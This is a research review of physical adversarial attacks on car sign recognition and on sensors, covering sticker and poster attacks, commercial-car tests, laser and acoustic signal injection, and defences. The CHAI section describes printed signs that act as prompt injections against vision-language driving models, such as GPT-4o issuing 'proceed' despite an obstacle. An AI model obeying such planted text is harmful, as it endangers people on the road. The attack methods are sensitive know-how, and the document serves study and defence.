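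The team also attached large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. In one run it labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right. Lu and colleagues inferred that an attack works only within a narrow range of distances, and that a car could defeat it by taking a majority vote over the frames.

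This was fair evidence about the attacks Lu and colleagues tried, none of which was designed to keep working when the viewpoint changed, but weaker evidence about distance. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs too, so an attack could not lower detection much further. Coarser patterns, computed against a sign classifier, worked better from farther away. One cut detection from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, but only from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that works from most viewpoints, and said the danger would be small only if no one could.

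Within days, OpenAI researchers had an answer for classifiers. One of them, Anish Athalye, told Quartz (*Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*) that they had wondered whether a determined attacker could break the supposedly simple fix. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) confirmed that enlarging an ordinary adversarial image by as little as 0.2% can undo its effect. But the researchers then computed a perturbation against many randomly enlarged, rotated and shifted copies of a cat picture, and the classifier kept mislabelling the printed cat as the camera moved. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) describes the method, which averages over views, as RP2 does. RP2 also adds real photographs to the simulated views and alters an existing full-size object.

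Neither result involved a detector, and the Illinois group emphasized this in October. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own pictures and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The RP2 researchers had supplied full-resolution videos on request and commented on the manuscript.

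Lu and colleagues offered several explanations:

- A tight crop resized to a standard shape looks much the same from any distance, so cropping had removed much of the variation that RP2 was supposed to survive.
- The sign classifiers received images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker may have to change more pixels.
- A detector's boxes are imprecise, which means that the pattern reaches the labelling stage in a slightly different place each time.
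- A detector also uses the surroundings of the sign, which the crop had cut away.

The random-crop test partly supports the argument about imprecise boxes, since the attack's success rate fell but did not collapse. The test cannot distinguish between the other explanations. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. Their evidence for this narrower claim was strong because they used the same signs that had fooled the classifiers.

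### Fooling a detector

That changed in December 2017, when both groups reported success. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) briefly previewed their results in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, describing a video in which YOLO missed a stop sign with two stickers on it until the camera was close. They noted that a car would probably be too near to brake safely by then.

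The Illinois group found the task harder. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used videos of a camera approaching a stop sign to compute patterns covering the whole sign, and tested them against Faster R-CNN. Three patterns worked when inserted into videos digitally. Only the most extreme one was reasonably effective when printed, and its effect depended on the background. Faster R-CNN detected a bright version of it in 1 of 35 frames against trees, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary sign. It detected the altered sign in 22 of 24 frames against the sky at close range. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign worked only occasionally, even digitally. Lu and colleagues now accepted that physical attacks on detectors were possible, but they thought the box-drawing step was a natural defence.

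Researchers at Michigan and Washington presented their full reply at WOOT, a security workshop. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) explain how they adapted RP2 to YOLO v2. This detector divides a scene into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. For every box, it estimates whether there is an object inside and assigns a probability to each of 80 kinds of object. The attack fails if the detector still recognizes the sign in any box.

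The new loss was therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box. Minimising it lowers whichever box's probability is currently highest, until none exceeds the detection threshold, normally 25%. This is a hiding attack, in which the detector misses a real object. The researchers' first attempts failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the image, so they placed and rotated it at random in each round of the computation.

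They also changed the term that measured the size of the perturbation. The original norm had produced speckled patterns that lost their effect at a distance, so they replaced it with total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels, the changes 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 have a total variation of 1, although their L1 and L2 norms are equal. If a distant camera merges each pair of pixels into one, the first pattern blurs into a uniform 0.5, 0.5, while the second becomes 0, 1 and is still visible.

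The team tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one near the top and one near the bottom. They started filming 30 feet away and stopped when the sign left the picture. To test transfer, they also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the patterns. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

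| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These figures show that processing whole scenes does not make detectors safe. They are less strict than the RP2 results, however, because they count every missed frame as a success for the attacker, and there is no matching count for an unaltered sign. The Faster R-CNN software also reported an object only when it was at least 80% confident, so a sign it rated at 75% counted as missed.

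The two groups' findings also agree more than their titles suggest. Outdoors, stickers computed for YOLO hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in fewer than one frame in five, and Lu and colleagues had rarely fooled that detector with small patterns computed directly against it. Evtimov's poster *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors* claims that detectors are "not any more safe" than classifiers. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, that detectors are vulnerable but harder to fool than classifiers, particularly for an attacker who has to use stickers computed for a different model.

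*ShapeShifter* (2018), by other researchers, attacked Faster R-CNN directly. It adapted OpenAI's averaging method to make the detector report a particular wrong object, which is harder than hiding the sign. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the attack used posters that replaced the whole sign, so it did not show whether small stickers could do the same.

The WOOT paper also reports an early version of an appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that does not exist. The team put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The team spent much less time on this attack, and it was sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement.

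The stickers meant to hide the sign failed in poor light, from far away or at a sharp angle, because the camera recorded only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering and lost the details of the pattern. They also did badly once they began to leave the picture, since the visible part of the sign then looked normal. Eykholt and colleagues suggested that an attacker might do better in these conditions by attaching something to the edge of the sign to change its outline.

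They tested the detector on its own, but in a car other software processes its output before the brakes engage. A car would normally act on a majority of frames, and the attack hid the sign from YOLO in most of them. It remained unclear whether that would be enough to make a whole vehicle miss a stop sign, and other researchers later studied this question with commercial cars.

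## Do sign attacks work on cars that people can buy?

Eykholt and colleagues had access to the detector's weights and counted the frames in which it missed the sign. An attacker of a commercial car doesn't have the weights, and the driver sees only what the car finally displays. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large test of published attacks under these conditions. Most of them work at the University of California, Irvine, with Chen, the former Michigan researcher. They found only two earlier projects that had tried printed sign attacks on a commercial car. Each tested a single car model, and one project did not name the model.

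### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they tested. They called the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised speed limit signs, and C2 recognised both.

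Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between academic models in physical tests. One was the 2018 version of RP2, whose stickers target an object detector. The others were SIB, published in 2019, and FTE, published in 2022. Nobody had released code for any of them, so the team rebuilt all three from the papers and consulted the original researchers. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt RP2 hid the sign in 60.5% of frames, compared with the published 63.5%. The rebuilt FTE matched its published rate almost exactly, and the rebuilt SIB did better than its published rate.

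The researchers computed each attack against two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which stood in for the cars' unknown software. They used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings of a car with a sign it could recognise made 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of a parking structure in bright afternoon light.

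The researchers judged each run by the car's display. A stop sign should appear on the display before the car passes the real sign. The cars showed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign, because the limit applies to the road beyond it. An attack succeeded if the sign was missing from the display when the driver needed it.

Every car displayed the unaltered signs in every run. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car also displayed the altered sign in all three runs. In the other two, RP2 computed against Faster R-CNN and SIB computed against YOLO v5 each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Neither attack hid the speed limit sign from C2. FTE fooled none of the four cars, although its original paper had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

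The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when their attacks transferred to another model. The figures are not directly comparable, because the papers counted frames and this study counted what drivers would see. Academic results could also understate an attack's success. RP2's stickers had hidden a sign from an unfamiliar detector in only 18.9% of outdoor frames, yet they succeeded against C2 in all three runs. Wang and colleagues could not establish why C2 was so vulnerable, but they suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or that it may run an older model. They ruled out the possibility that the other attacks failed because the cars had looked the signs up on a map, since no map would include temporary signs on a roof.

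### Signs stored in the car's memory

The low success rate led the researchers to look for something in the cars that academic tests lacked. They parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and C2 kept the stop sign on its display until it passed the spot.

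Wang and colleagues use the term spatial memorisation to mean that the system stores a sign's type and position until the car has passed that position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for less than three seconds.

This design makes hiding attacks much harder. If the car detects the sign clearly for one second anywhere on its approach, it stores the sign, even if stickers hide it for the rest of the approach. The design also makes appearing attacks easier, because a brief false detection is enough to put a sign on the display.

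| Car and sign | Still stored after 60 seconds | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory cannot explain every failure, however. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it did not store signs, and the only car that any attack fooled did store them. The attacks on C1 probably failed because they did not transfer to its model, and the same may be true of many of the other failed attacks. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a potential major factor, and they had no way to switch it off and repeat the test.

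### Scoring the whole approach

Earlier papers usually averaged an attack's success over all frames, which doesn't show where on the approach the attack worked. Suppose an attack always fails in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, for an average of 50%. If the car stores signs, an appearing attack with this pattern always succeeds, while a hiding attack never does, because the car has stored the sign before the stickers start to work.

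Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two system-level measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Let d be the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it takes to store a sign. The car travels vt while storing a sign, so the approach contains m = d/(vt) memory segments. If a car detects a sign from 30 metres, travels at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) and takes half a second to store the sign, the approach contains about 4.5 segments.

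A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, while an appearing attack needs only one. If f₁ to fₘ are the success rates in the segments, then:

SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five segments and a 50% success rate in each, SysHA is 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%, and SysAA is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%. The frame average would be 50% for both attacks.

Researchers usually measure success over fixed ranges of distance, which rarely match the memory segments. If there are n ranges, the full formula for SysHA raises the success rate in each range to the power m/n and multiplies the results. The formula for SysAA does the same with the failure rates.

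The team then applied SysHA to RP2 in its original white-box setting, against YOLO v2. They printed the stickers and measured them outdoors.

| Distance from the sign | Frames in which RP2 hid it |
|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% |

RP2's six rates average 56.8%. If a car needs 5 metres to store a sign, each range is one memory segment, and SysHA is the product of the six rates, about 0.7%. A car that takes longer to store a sign has fewer chances to do so, so the attack succeeds more often. RP2's SysHA was 6.6% when averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The same calculation lowered FTE from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB, the strongest of the three attacks, from 87.1% to 45.1%.

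These scores depend on two assumptions. The researchers knew only that the cars could store a sign within one second, so they averaged over a range of times instead of using a measured one. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the segments are independent. In the five-segment example, if the light on a given day determined whether the stickers worked in all five segments or in none, the hiding attack would succeed 50% of the time instead of 3%.

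SysHA also doesn't measure how late the car detects the sign. RP2 hid the stop sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres and was least effective between 5 and 10 metres. If the car first displays the sign at 10 metres, the attack counts as a failure, but at 30 mph the car reaches the sign three-quarters of a second later, probably too soon to brake safely. RP2 may therefore be more dangerous than a score of 6.6% suggests, at least in a car that relies on its camera to stop.

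### How far the car tests can be trusted

The team kept to 5 mph because it was the structure's speed limit, and this low speed probably made the attacks harder. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph but only about two seconds at 30 mph. If the car can store a sign in one second, and an attack succeeds in 90% of segments, the attacker's chance under SysHA is 25% at the lower speed and 81% at the higher one. Some of the attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work on a road. The low speed also makes the two successes against C2 more impressive, because the stickers had to keep working throughout a slow approach.

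Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. But if many of the attacks worked only some of the time, at least a few combinations should have had mixed results, and none did. Testing one car already took over two hours, and Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

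The use of rebuilt attacks is less of a concern for RP2 and SIB, since both worked on a real car. FTE's complete failure is harder to interpret. The rebuilt version matched the published rate in the original conditions, but it may still lack some detail of the original attack.

The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, including one they did not test, and assumes that every car of a brand behaves like the one model they drove. In the tests, published hiding attacks usually failed, but at least one popular model had a serious weakness. The team reported its findings to the manufacturers, but drivers cannot find out whether they own a C2.

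### Earlier cars that misread speed limits

Two earlier demonstrations had much higher success rates, partly because the researchers selected or adjusted their signs until they worked. Both made a car misread the speed limit, which is a different goal from hiding a sign.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, altered images of speed limit signs to fool their own classifiers. They used only shades of grey so that the changes could pass for wear or sun damage. Because printing every design would have been expensive, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from different angles at 7 to 15 metres, and ran the photographs through another classifier. About 100 signs fooled it from more than 90% of the usable angles, and the team made the final selection by hand.

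Morgulis and colleagues then drove a production car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and read the output of its sign-recognition system from the CAN bus. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure. Some signs froze the recognition system for about a minute, and they counted these as successes.

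The 40% rate applies only to signs that had passed this selection, so it does not contradict the low rate in the later study, which tested each design without screening. An attacker with a car of the same model can also test many signs in private and use only the best one.

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee's report of the second demonstration, describes how its researchers simplified the attack. They began with four computed stickers on a 35 mph sign, which made the camera in a 2016 Tesla read 85 mph. They removed the stickers one at a time, and the camera kept misreading the sign. In the end, a 2-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 was enough.

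The camera was a Mobileye EyeQ3, which The Register (2020) reported was in more than 40 million vehicles. The misreading could affect the speed of these Teslas because the driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the detected limit. In the test, the car then began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both test cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee said the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

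The researchers did not claim that motorists were in serious danger, according to Fortune (2020). They told The Register that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake. Mobileye replied that a person could also have misread the altered sign, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. That is fair about the digit, but few people would believe an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road, and the car did not check whether the limit was plausible. Neither company planned to fix the existing cars. The newest Mobileye camera resisted the tape in what McAfee called very limited testing, and Tesla's newest cars at the time did not appear to read speed limit signs.

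*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* targeted an off-the-shelf driver-assistance product and showed that an attacker could work remotely, using a drone. These demonstrations show that particular products had exploitable flaws, but they provide little evidence of how common such flaws are. They also don't establish how spatial memorisation affects a misread sign. If a car reads 85 from far away and 35 from close up, the result depends on whether the later reading replaces the stored one, which Wang and colleagues left open.

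### False signs on two commercial cars

If cars store signs, an attack that makes a false sign appear should work much better than one that hides a real sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack, called DiffSign, on cars from two leading brands. Some of these researchers had also carried out the four-car study.

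DiffSign uses an image generator to make a picture that a detector labels as a chosen sign but most people see as something else, such as sign-shaped street art with a ghost on it. At each step, one part of the loss pushes the detector towards the chosen label, while another compares the picture with a text description that omits the sign's own features, such as the word "STOP". An attacker could put the picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

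The team printed their pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and drove each car past them ten times per scenario. One car displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit and the other a false warning that children were crossing. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs across all scenarios. After each run, the researchers moved the car away and checked that its memory had cleared, so a sign stored on one run could not inflate the next result.

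This agrees with the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, but it does not prove that memory is the reason, because DiffSign also transfers unusually well. In a digital test on eight detectors, DiffSign succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 17% for SIB, an older appearing attack. Ma and colleagues tested only two cars and two types of sign, and they judged success by the cars' displays. In a separate experiment, a simulated car stopped unnecessarily in all ten trials, but it used an academic driving system.

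The disguise was also imperfect. Of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign picture contained a real sign, and only 41% thought they were likely to see such an image in daily life. These results were better than those for the older attacks that did not use the word "STOP", but a driver might still notice the picture.

### Signs that give a driving model orders

All these attacks exploit how a detector processes shapes and colours. Some experimental driving systems instead use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, such as "brake" or "turn left". Ordinary printed words can mislead these systems. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a sign could make such a system follow the attacker's driving decision instead of the intended one.

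As with the ChatGPT plugins, outside text influences the model, but here it enters through a camera. The attack is black-box, although the attacker can query the model and knows the developer's instructions to it.

The method has two stages. A second language model proposes short commands, and the researchers paste each one into several images of the scene to see whether the driving model follows it. The second model uses the results to suggest better commands. In the second stage, a search program tries combinations of the most promising words and colours, focusing on those that work most often across all the images.

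A sign's wording and appearance both affect whether the attack works. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, a "Proceed" sign had no effect in one colour scheme, but in another it made the system drive on. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English worked too, so an attacker could choose a language that few people nearby can read.

Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on DriveLM, a research system that prompts a vision-language model with questions about images from six cameras before choosing an action. On images they had not used to design the signs, DriveLM running on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command in 82% of cases, compared with 2% without a sign. With the smaller open model InternVL, the rate was 51%, but it was already 33% without a sign.

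They also printed signs for a small robotic car with another robot blocking its path. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with a sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with the sign beside the path, and 4.3% without a sign. One response mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe. The researchers scored the models' commands for photographs from the car's camera, so these figures are not collision rates.

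The tests used no production cars, and the models were general-purpose ones not specially trained for driving. The results therefore apply more to a possible design for future cars than to the sign-recognition systems now on sale. The weakness may be hard to remove from that design. A car that ignored all text could not follow a handwritten detour sign or a road worker's board, and a car cannot check the identity of every stranger on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction fits the circumstances, which is much harder than filtering out words.

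### Has anyone done this on a public road?

None of these studies and news reports describes a malicious attack on traffic with an altered or false sign. McAfee called its own work "highly academic", and Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* also described such hacks as academic. The lack of reports is only moderate evidence that no one has tried, because a strip of tape looks like ordinary vandalism and investigators might blame a driver for missing a stop sign. But attackers also have little reason to fool car cameras while people still do most of the driving, because removing a stop sign takes no machine learning and works on human drivers too.

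## False signals fed to a sensor by sound and light

In all the sign attacks, the camera accurately records a sign with stickers on it, and the software misinterprets the picture. Kevin Fu's group at Michigan attacked an earlier step, in which a sensor turns a physical quantity into a number. The group and its collaborators made accelerometers register motion that never happened and microphones register speech that nobody spoke. Fu's *Wicked Bizarre Physics of Sensor Security* sorts this research by what the attacker transmits: radio waves, sound or light.

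### From a physical quantity to a number

In a typical sensor circuit, a transducer turns the physical quantity into a small voltage, and an amplifier enlarges it. A low-pass filter then removes rapid changes, and a digitiser measures the remaining voltage at regular intervals. The software receives only the resulting numbers and normally treats them as accurate.

An accelerometer, which phones use to detect tilt and footsteps, contains a tiny mass m on springs. When the phone accelerates, the mass shifts by a distance d. Springs with a combined stiffness k pull on the mass with a force of kd, and force is mass times acceleration, so the size of the acceleration is kd/m. The chip measures only the shift, so anything else that moves the mass by the same distance produces the same reading.

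Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write that a sensor's conversion of a physical signal into an electrical one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". A sound wave carries no proof of its source, whereas a heart implant can require a secret key before accepting a radio command, as the 2008 defibrillator study proposed.

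### Radio waves that imitate a heartbeat

An attacker can also bypass the transducer and inject a voltage into the wire behind it. *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) did this with electromagnetic interference, using the wire as an unintended antenna. A microphone's signal is only about a millivolt before amplification, so an injected millivolt is as strong as the speech. The same millivolt rarely matters to a digital chip that runs on 2 volts, because the chip reads anything above 1 volt as a one and anything below as a zero.

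The wire picks up fast radio waves best, but sound is much slower. The team therefore varied the strength of a fast wave in step with the sound m they wanted to inject, as an AM radio station does. The voltage on the wire is then (1 + m) × cos(2πft), where f is the radio frequency, and it averages zero over each cycle whatever m is. A perfect amplifier would keep that average at zero, but real amplifiers also add a little of the voltage's square, which averages (1 + m)²/2. For m = 0.1, 0 and −0.1, that is 0.605, 0.5 and 0.405, so the average rises and falls with the sound. A low-pass filter removes the fast wave and leaves this slow signal.

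The researchers used less than 100 milliwatts to inject speech and music into webcams and a Bluetooth headset from up to 1 or 2 metres away. The injected signal averaged 0.72 on a standard intelligibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for sound from a loudspeaker. They also entered a credit card number on a bank's automated line by injecting keypad tones into the call.

Heart devices filter out fast signals but must let through signals as slow as a heartbeat. Foo Kune and colleagues therefore transmitted slow signals directly, using an amplifier of about 10 watts. A pacemaker stimulates the heart only when it detects no beat, so a false beat can keep it from doing so. In open air, the signals stopped a pacemaker and three defibrillators from pacing, at median maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres. One defibrillator also delivered a shock, at up to 1.67 metres.

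The attack's range fell sharply in conditions closer to a human body. With the devices and their wires under salt water, the team could not stop any of them from pacing. With only the tips of the wires in the water, the attack worked from at most 5 centimetres away, and in a synthetic human from 8 centimetres. An attack from across a room with this equipment is therefore very unlikely, although a stronger transmitter would reach farther.

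### Sound that an accelerometer reports as motion

Ordinary sound barely moves the mass inside an accelerometer. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues used resonance to make it move much more. A mass on a spring has a frequency at which it naturally swings, and small pushes at that frequency add up. For one common chip, that frequency was 2.9 kHz, a high but audible tone.

The researchers tested 40 chips, two each of 20 models from five manufacturers. They held a speaker 10 centimetres above each motionless chip and played tones from 2 to 30 kHz at about 110 decibels. Seventeen models registered false motion at some frequency, and the other three were automotive models. The two chips of each model behaved identically, so an attacker could practise on their own chip of the same model.

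In 15 models (75%), the readings fluctuated because the filter had let some of the vibration through to the digitiser. An attacker can turn this fluctuation into a steady false reading through aliasing, which occurs when a digitiser measures a wave too rarely to follow it. If the digitiser takes 150 measurements a second while the mass vibrates at 3,300 Hz, exactly 22 cycles pass between measurements, so each one falls at the same point in the wave and the readings stay constant. At 3,280 Hz, the readings would instead form a false wave of 20 Hz.

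The attacker therefore chooses a tone near resonance that is a multiple of the sampling rate, then varies its loudness or timing to move the false reading up and down. Trippel and colleagues made the readings trace the word "WALNUT". They kept control for only one or two seconds on digital chips, whose digitisers have imperfect timing, but for up to 30 seconds on some sensors with steadier timing.

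Thirteen models (65%), including 11 of those 15, gave a constant false reading without any aliasing. The vibration produced a voltage beyond the range of the amplifier, which cut off one side of the wave more than the other. For example, the voltages 3, 0, −3 and 0 average zero. If the amplifier cannot exceed 2, they become 2, 0, −3 and 0, which average −0.25. The filter removes the vibration but keeps this average, and a louder sound shifts the average further. The digitiser's timing doesn't matter, so the attacker can keep control indefinitely.

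Trippel and colleagues used this weakness to steer a toy car. A phone app drove the car forward when the user held the phone flat and backward when they held it upright. The researchers left a Samsung Galaxy S5 upright and played a sound file through its own speaker. The file's changing loudness made the accelerometer report different tilts, so the car went forward, stopped and reversed. They also played a tone to a motionless Fitbit One fitness tracker for about 40 minutes. It counted 2,100 steps, which earned 21 points in a rewards programme, though the researchers did not claim any reward.

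The toy car was an easy target because the phone's speaker sat next to the sensor and the team had loaded the file beforehand. A phone's construction also affects the size of the false reading, which reached 2 g (twice the acceleration of gravity) in the Galaxy S5 but only 0.4 g in a Galaxy Note 3 with the same accelerometer. Tu, Lin and colleagues later argued in *Injected and Delivered* that earlier acoustic attacks had neglected drift in the sampling rate, and that few had therefore shown effective control of sensors inside real systems. *WALNUT* did measure how imperfect timing cut short its aliasing attack, but did not overcome the problem.

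### Laser light that a microphone reports as speech

In *Light Commands*, a collaboration between Michigan and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) varied a laser's brightness to match a recorded voice command. When they aimed the laser at a microphone's opening, the microphone produced the same signal as if someone had spoken. Unlike sound, which fades with distance, a laser beam stays narrow.

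To find out why, the researchers opened a microphone and shone a fine beam of light on its parts. They got the strongest signal from the chip that processes the microphone's voltage. Light creates a current in a semiconductor (the photoelectric effect), and the chip passes this current on as sound. After they covered the chip with opaque resin, it no longer responded, but the thin diaphragm that normally vibrates with sound still did. They suspect that light moves the diaphragm through the photoacoustic effect. A later poster on *Light Commands* describes preliminary evidence that several photoelectric and photoacoustic effects combine.

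The team tested 17 voice-controlled products. An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised every test command three times in a row. The table shows some of the results. A plus sign means the attack still worked at the end of the corridor, and a dash means the team did not test the device at that power.

| Device | Power needed at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
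| Google Home speaker | 0.5 mW | 110 m+ | 50 m+ |
| Echo Plus speaker, 1st generation | 2.4 mW | 110 m+ | 50 m+ |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 1.7 mW | 70 m | 50 m+ |
| Google Home Mini speaker | 16 mW | – | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | – | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | – | 5 m |

The researchers also used a laser at 5 milliwatts, the US limit for consumer laser pointers, to send commands from a bell tower to a Google Home 75 metres away, behind a closed double-glazed window in another building.

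What an attacker gains depends on what the owner has connected to the device. Smart speakers accepted commands from any voice, including commands to unlock a door. Phones and tablets checked that the voice was the owner's, but only for the wake phrase, such as "Hey Siri", and a synthetic voice passed the check on all four devices the researchers tested. One smart lock required a PIN but allowed unlimited guesses. At 13 seconds a guess, a program speaking to the Google Home could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 36 hours. The researchers also used voice commands to unlock a Ford and start its engine, but the engine stopped when they shifted out of park.

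The attacker needs a clear line of sight and careful aim, which makes a phone in someone's hand a difficult target. A person in the room may notice the device light up or answer, although the attacker can first turn its volume down. An infrared beam is invisible, but Sugawara and colleagues tested one only from about 30 centimetres away because of the danger to their eyes.

### Sound that blurs a camera's picture

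*Poltergeist* (2021), by Ji, Cheng and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Michigan, combined a false sensor signal with the weaknesses of object detectors. It attacked the image stabiliser, which uses motion sensors to correct for a shaking camera. If sound makes the sensors register motion when the camera is still, the stabiliser corrects for motion that isn't there. If it shifts the image by ten pixels during an exposure, each bright point becomes a streak ten pixels long, and the detector may mislabel the blurred object.

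The journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, reports attacks that hide objects, create false ones or change their labels. The attacks worked against five object detectors and two lane detectors. Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine* credits Fu with making self-driving cars "hallucinate", but those results concern detection software, not whole cars.

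### Why a more robust model is not enough

Retraining a classifier on altered signs can defend against a sticker attack, but retraining a speech recogniser doesn't defend against *Light Commands*, because the recogniser makes no mistake. The microphone delivers a clear "open the garage door", and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. A better recogniser might make the attack easier by transcribing weaker signals. The toy car's app likewise responded as intended to the tilt the phone reported. Encrypting or signing the sensor's output would not help either, since the number is already false when the digitiser produces it.

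*Poltergeist* is a partial exception because its attack works only if the detector makes a mistake. Training on blurred pictures might prevent some of these mistakes, but it can't restore details that the blur has erased, and the stabiliser would still respond to the sound.

### Repairing the circuit and checking the signal

Better filters would stop part of the *WALNUT* attack. Most of the accelerometers took fewer than 1,500 measurements a second, so they could accurately record vibrations only up to 750 Hz. Most resonances were above 2,500 Hz, so a filter could remove the sound without losing real motion. But it cannot undo the shift that arises in the amplifier. Preventing the shift requires an amplifier with a wider range or another filter in front of it, which adds cost and may use more power. Foam around the chip blocks sound but takes up space.

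For devices already in use, Trippel and colleagues proposed changing when the digitiser takes its measurements. A small random delay before each measurement prevents the attacker from making them all fall at the same point of the wave, so averaging cancels most of the false signal. The digitiser can instead measure twice, half a vibration cycle apart. If the true acceleration is 0.2 g and the sound adds 0.8 g to one measurement, it subtracts 0.8 g from the other. The readings are 1.0 g and −0.6 g, which average to the true 0.2 g.

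Both methods weakened the aliasing attack in tests on two sensors, but neither stops the attack that overloads the amplifier, and 13 of the 20 models were vulnerable to that attack. Both also need software that controls when measurements are taken, and the researchers assume this control only for analog sensors with a separate digitiser. Only two of the 17 affected models were analog, so few existing products could use either method.

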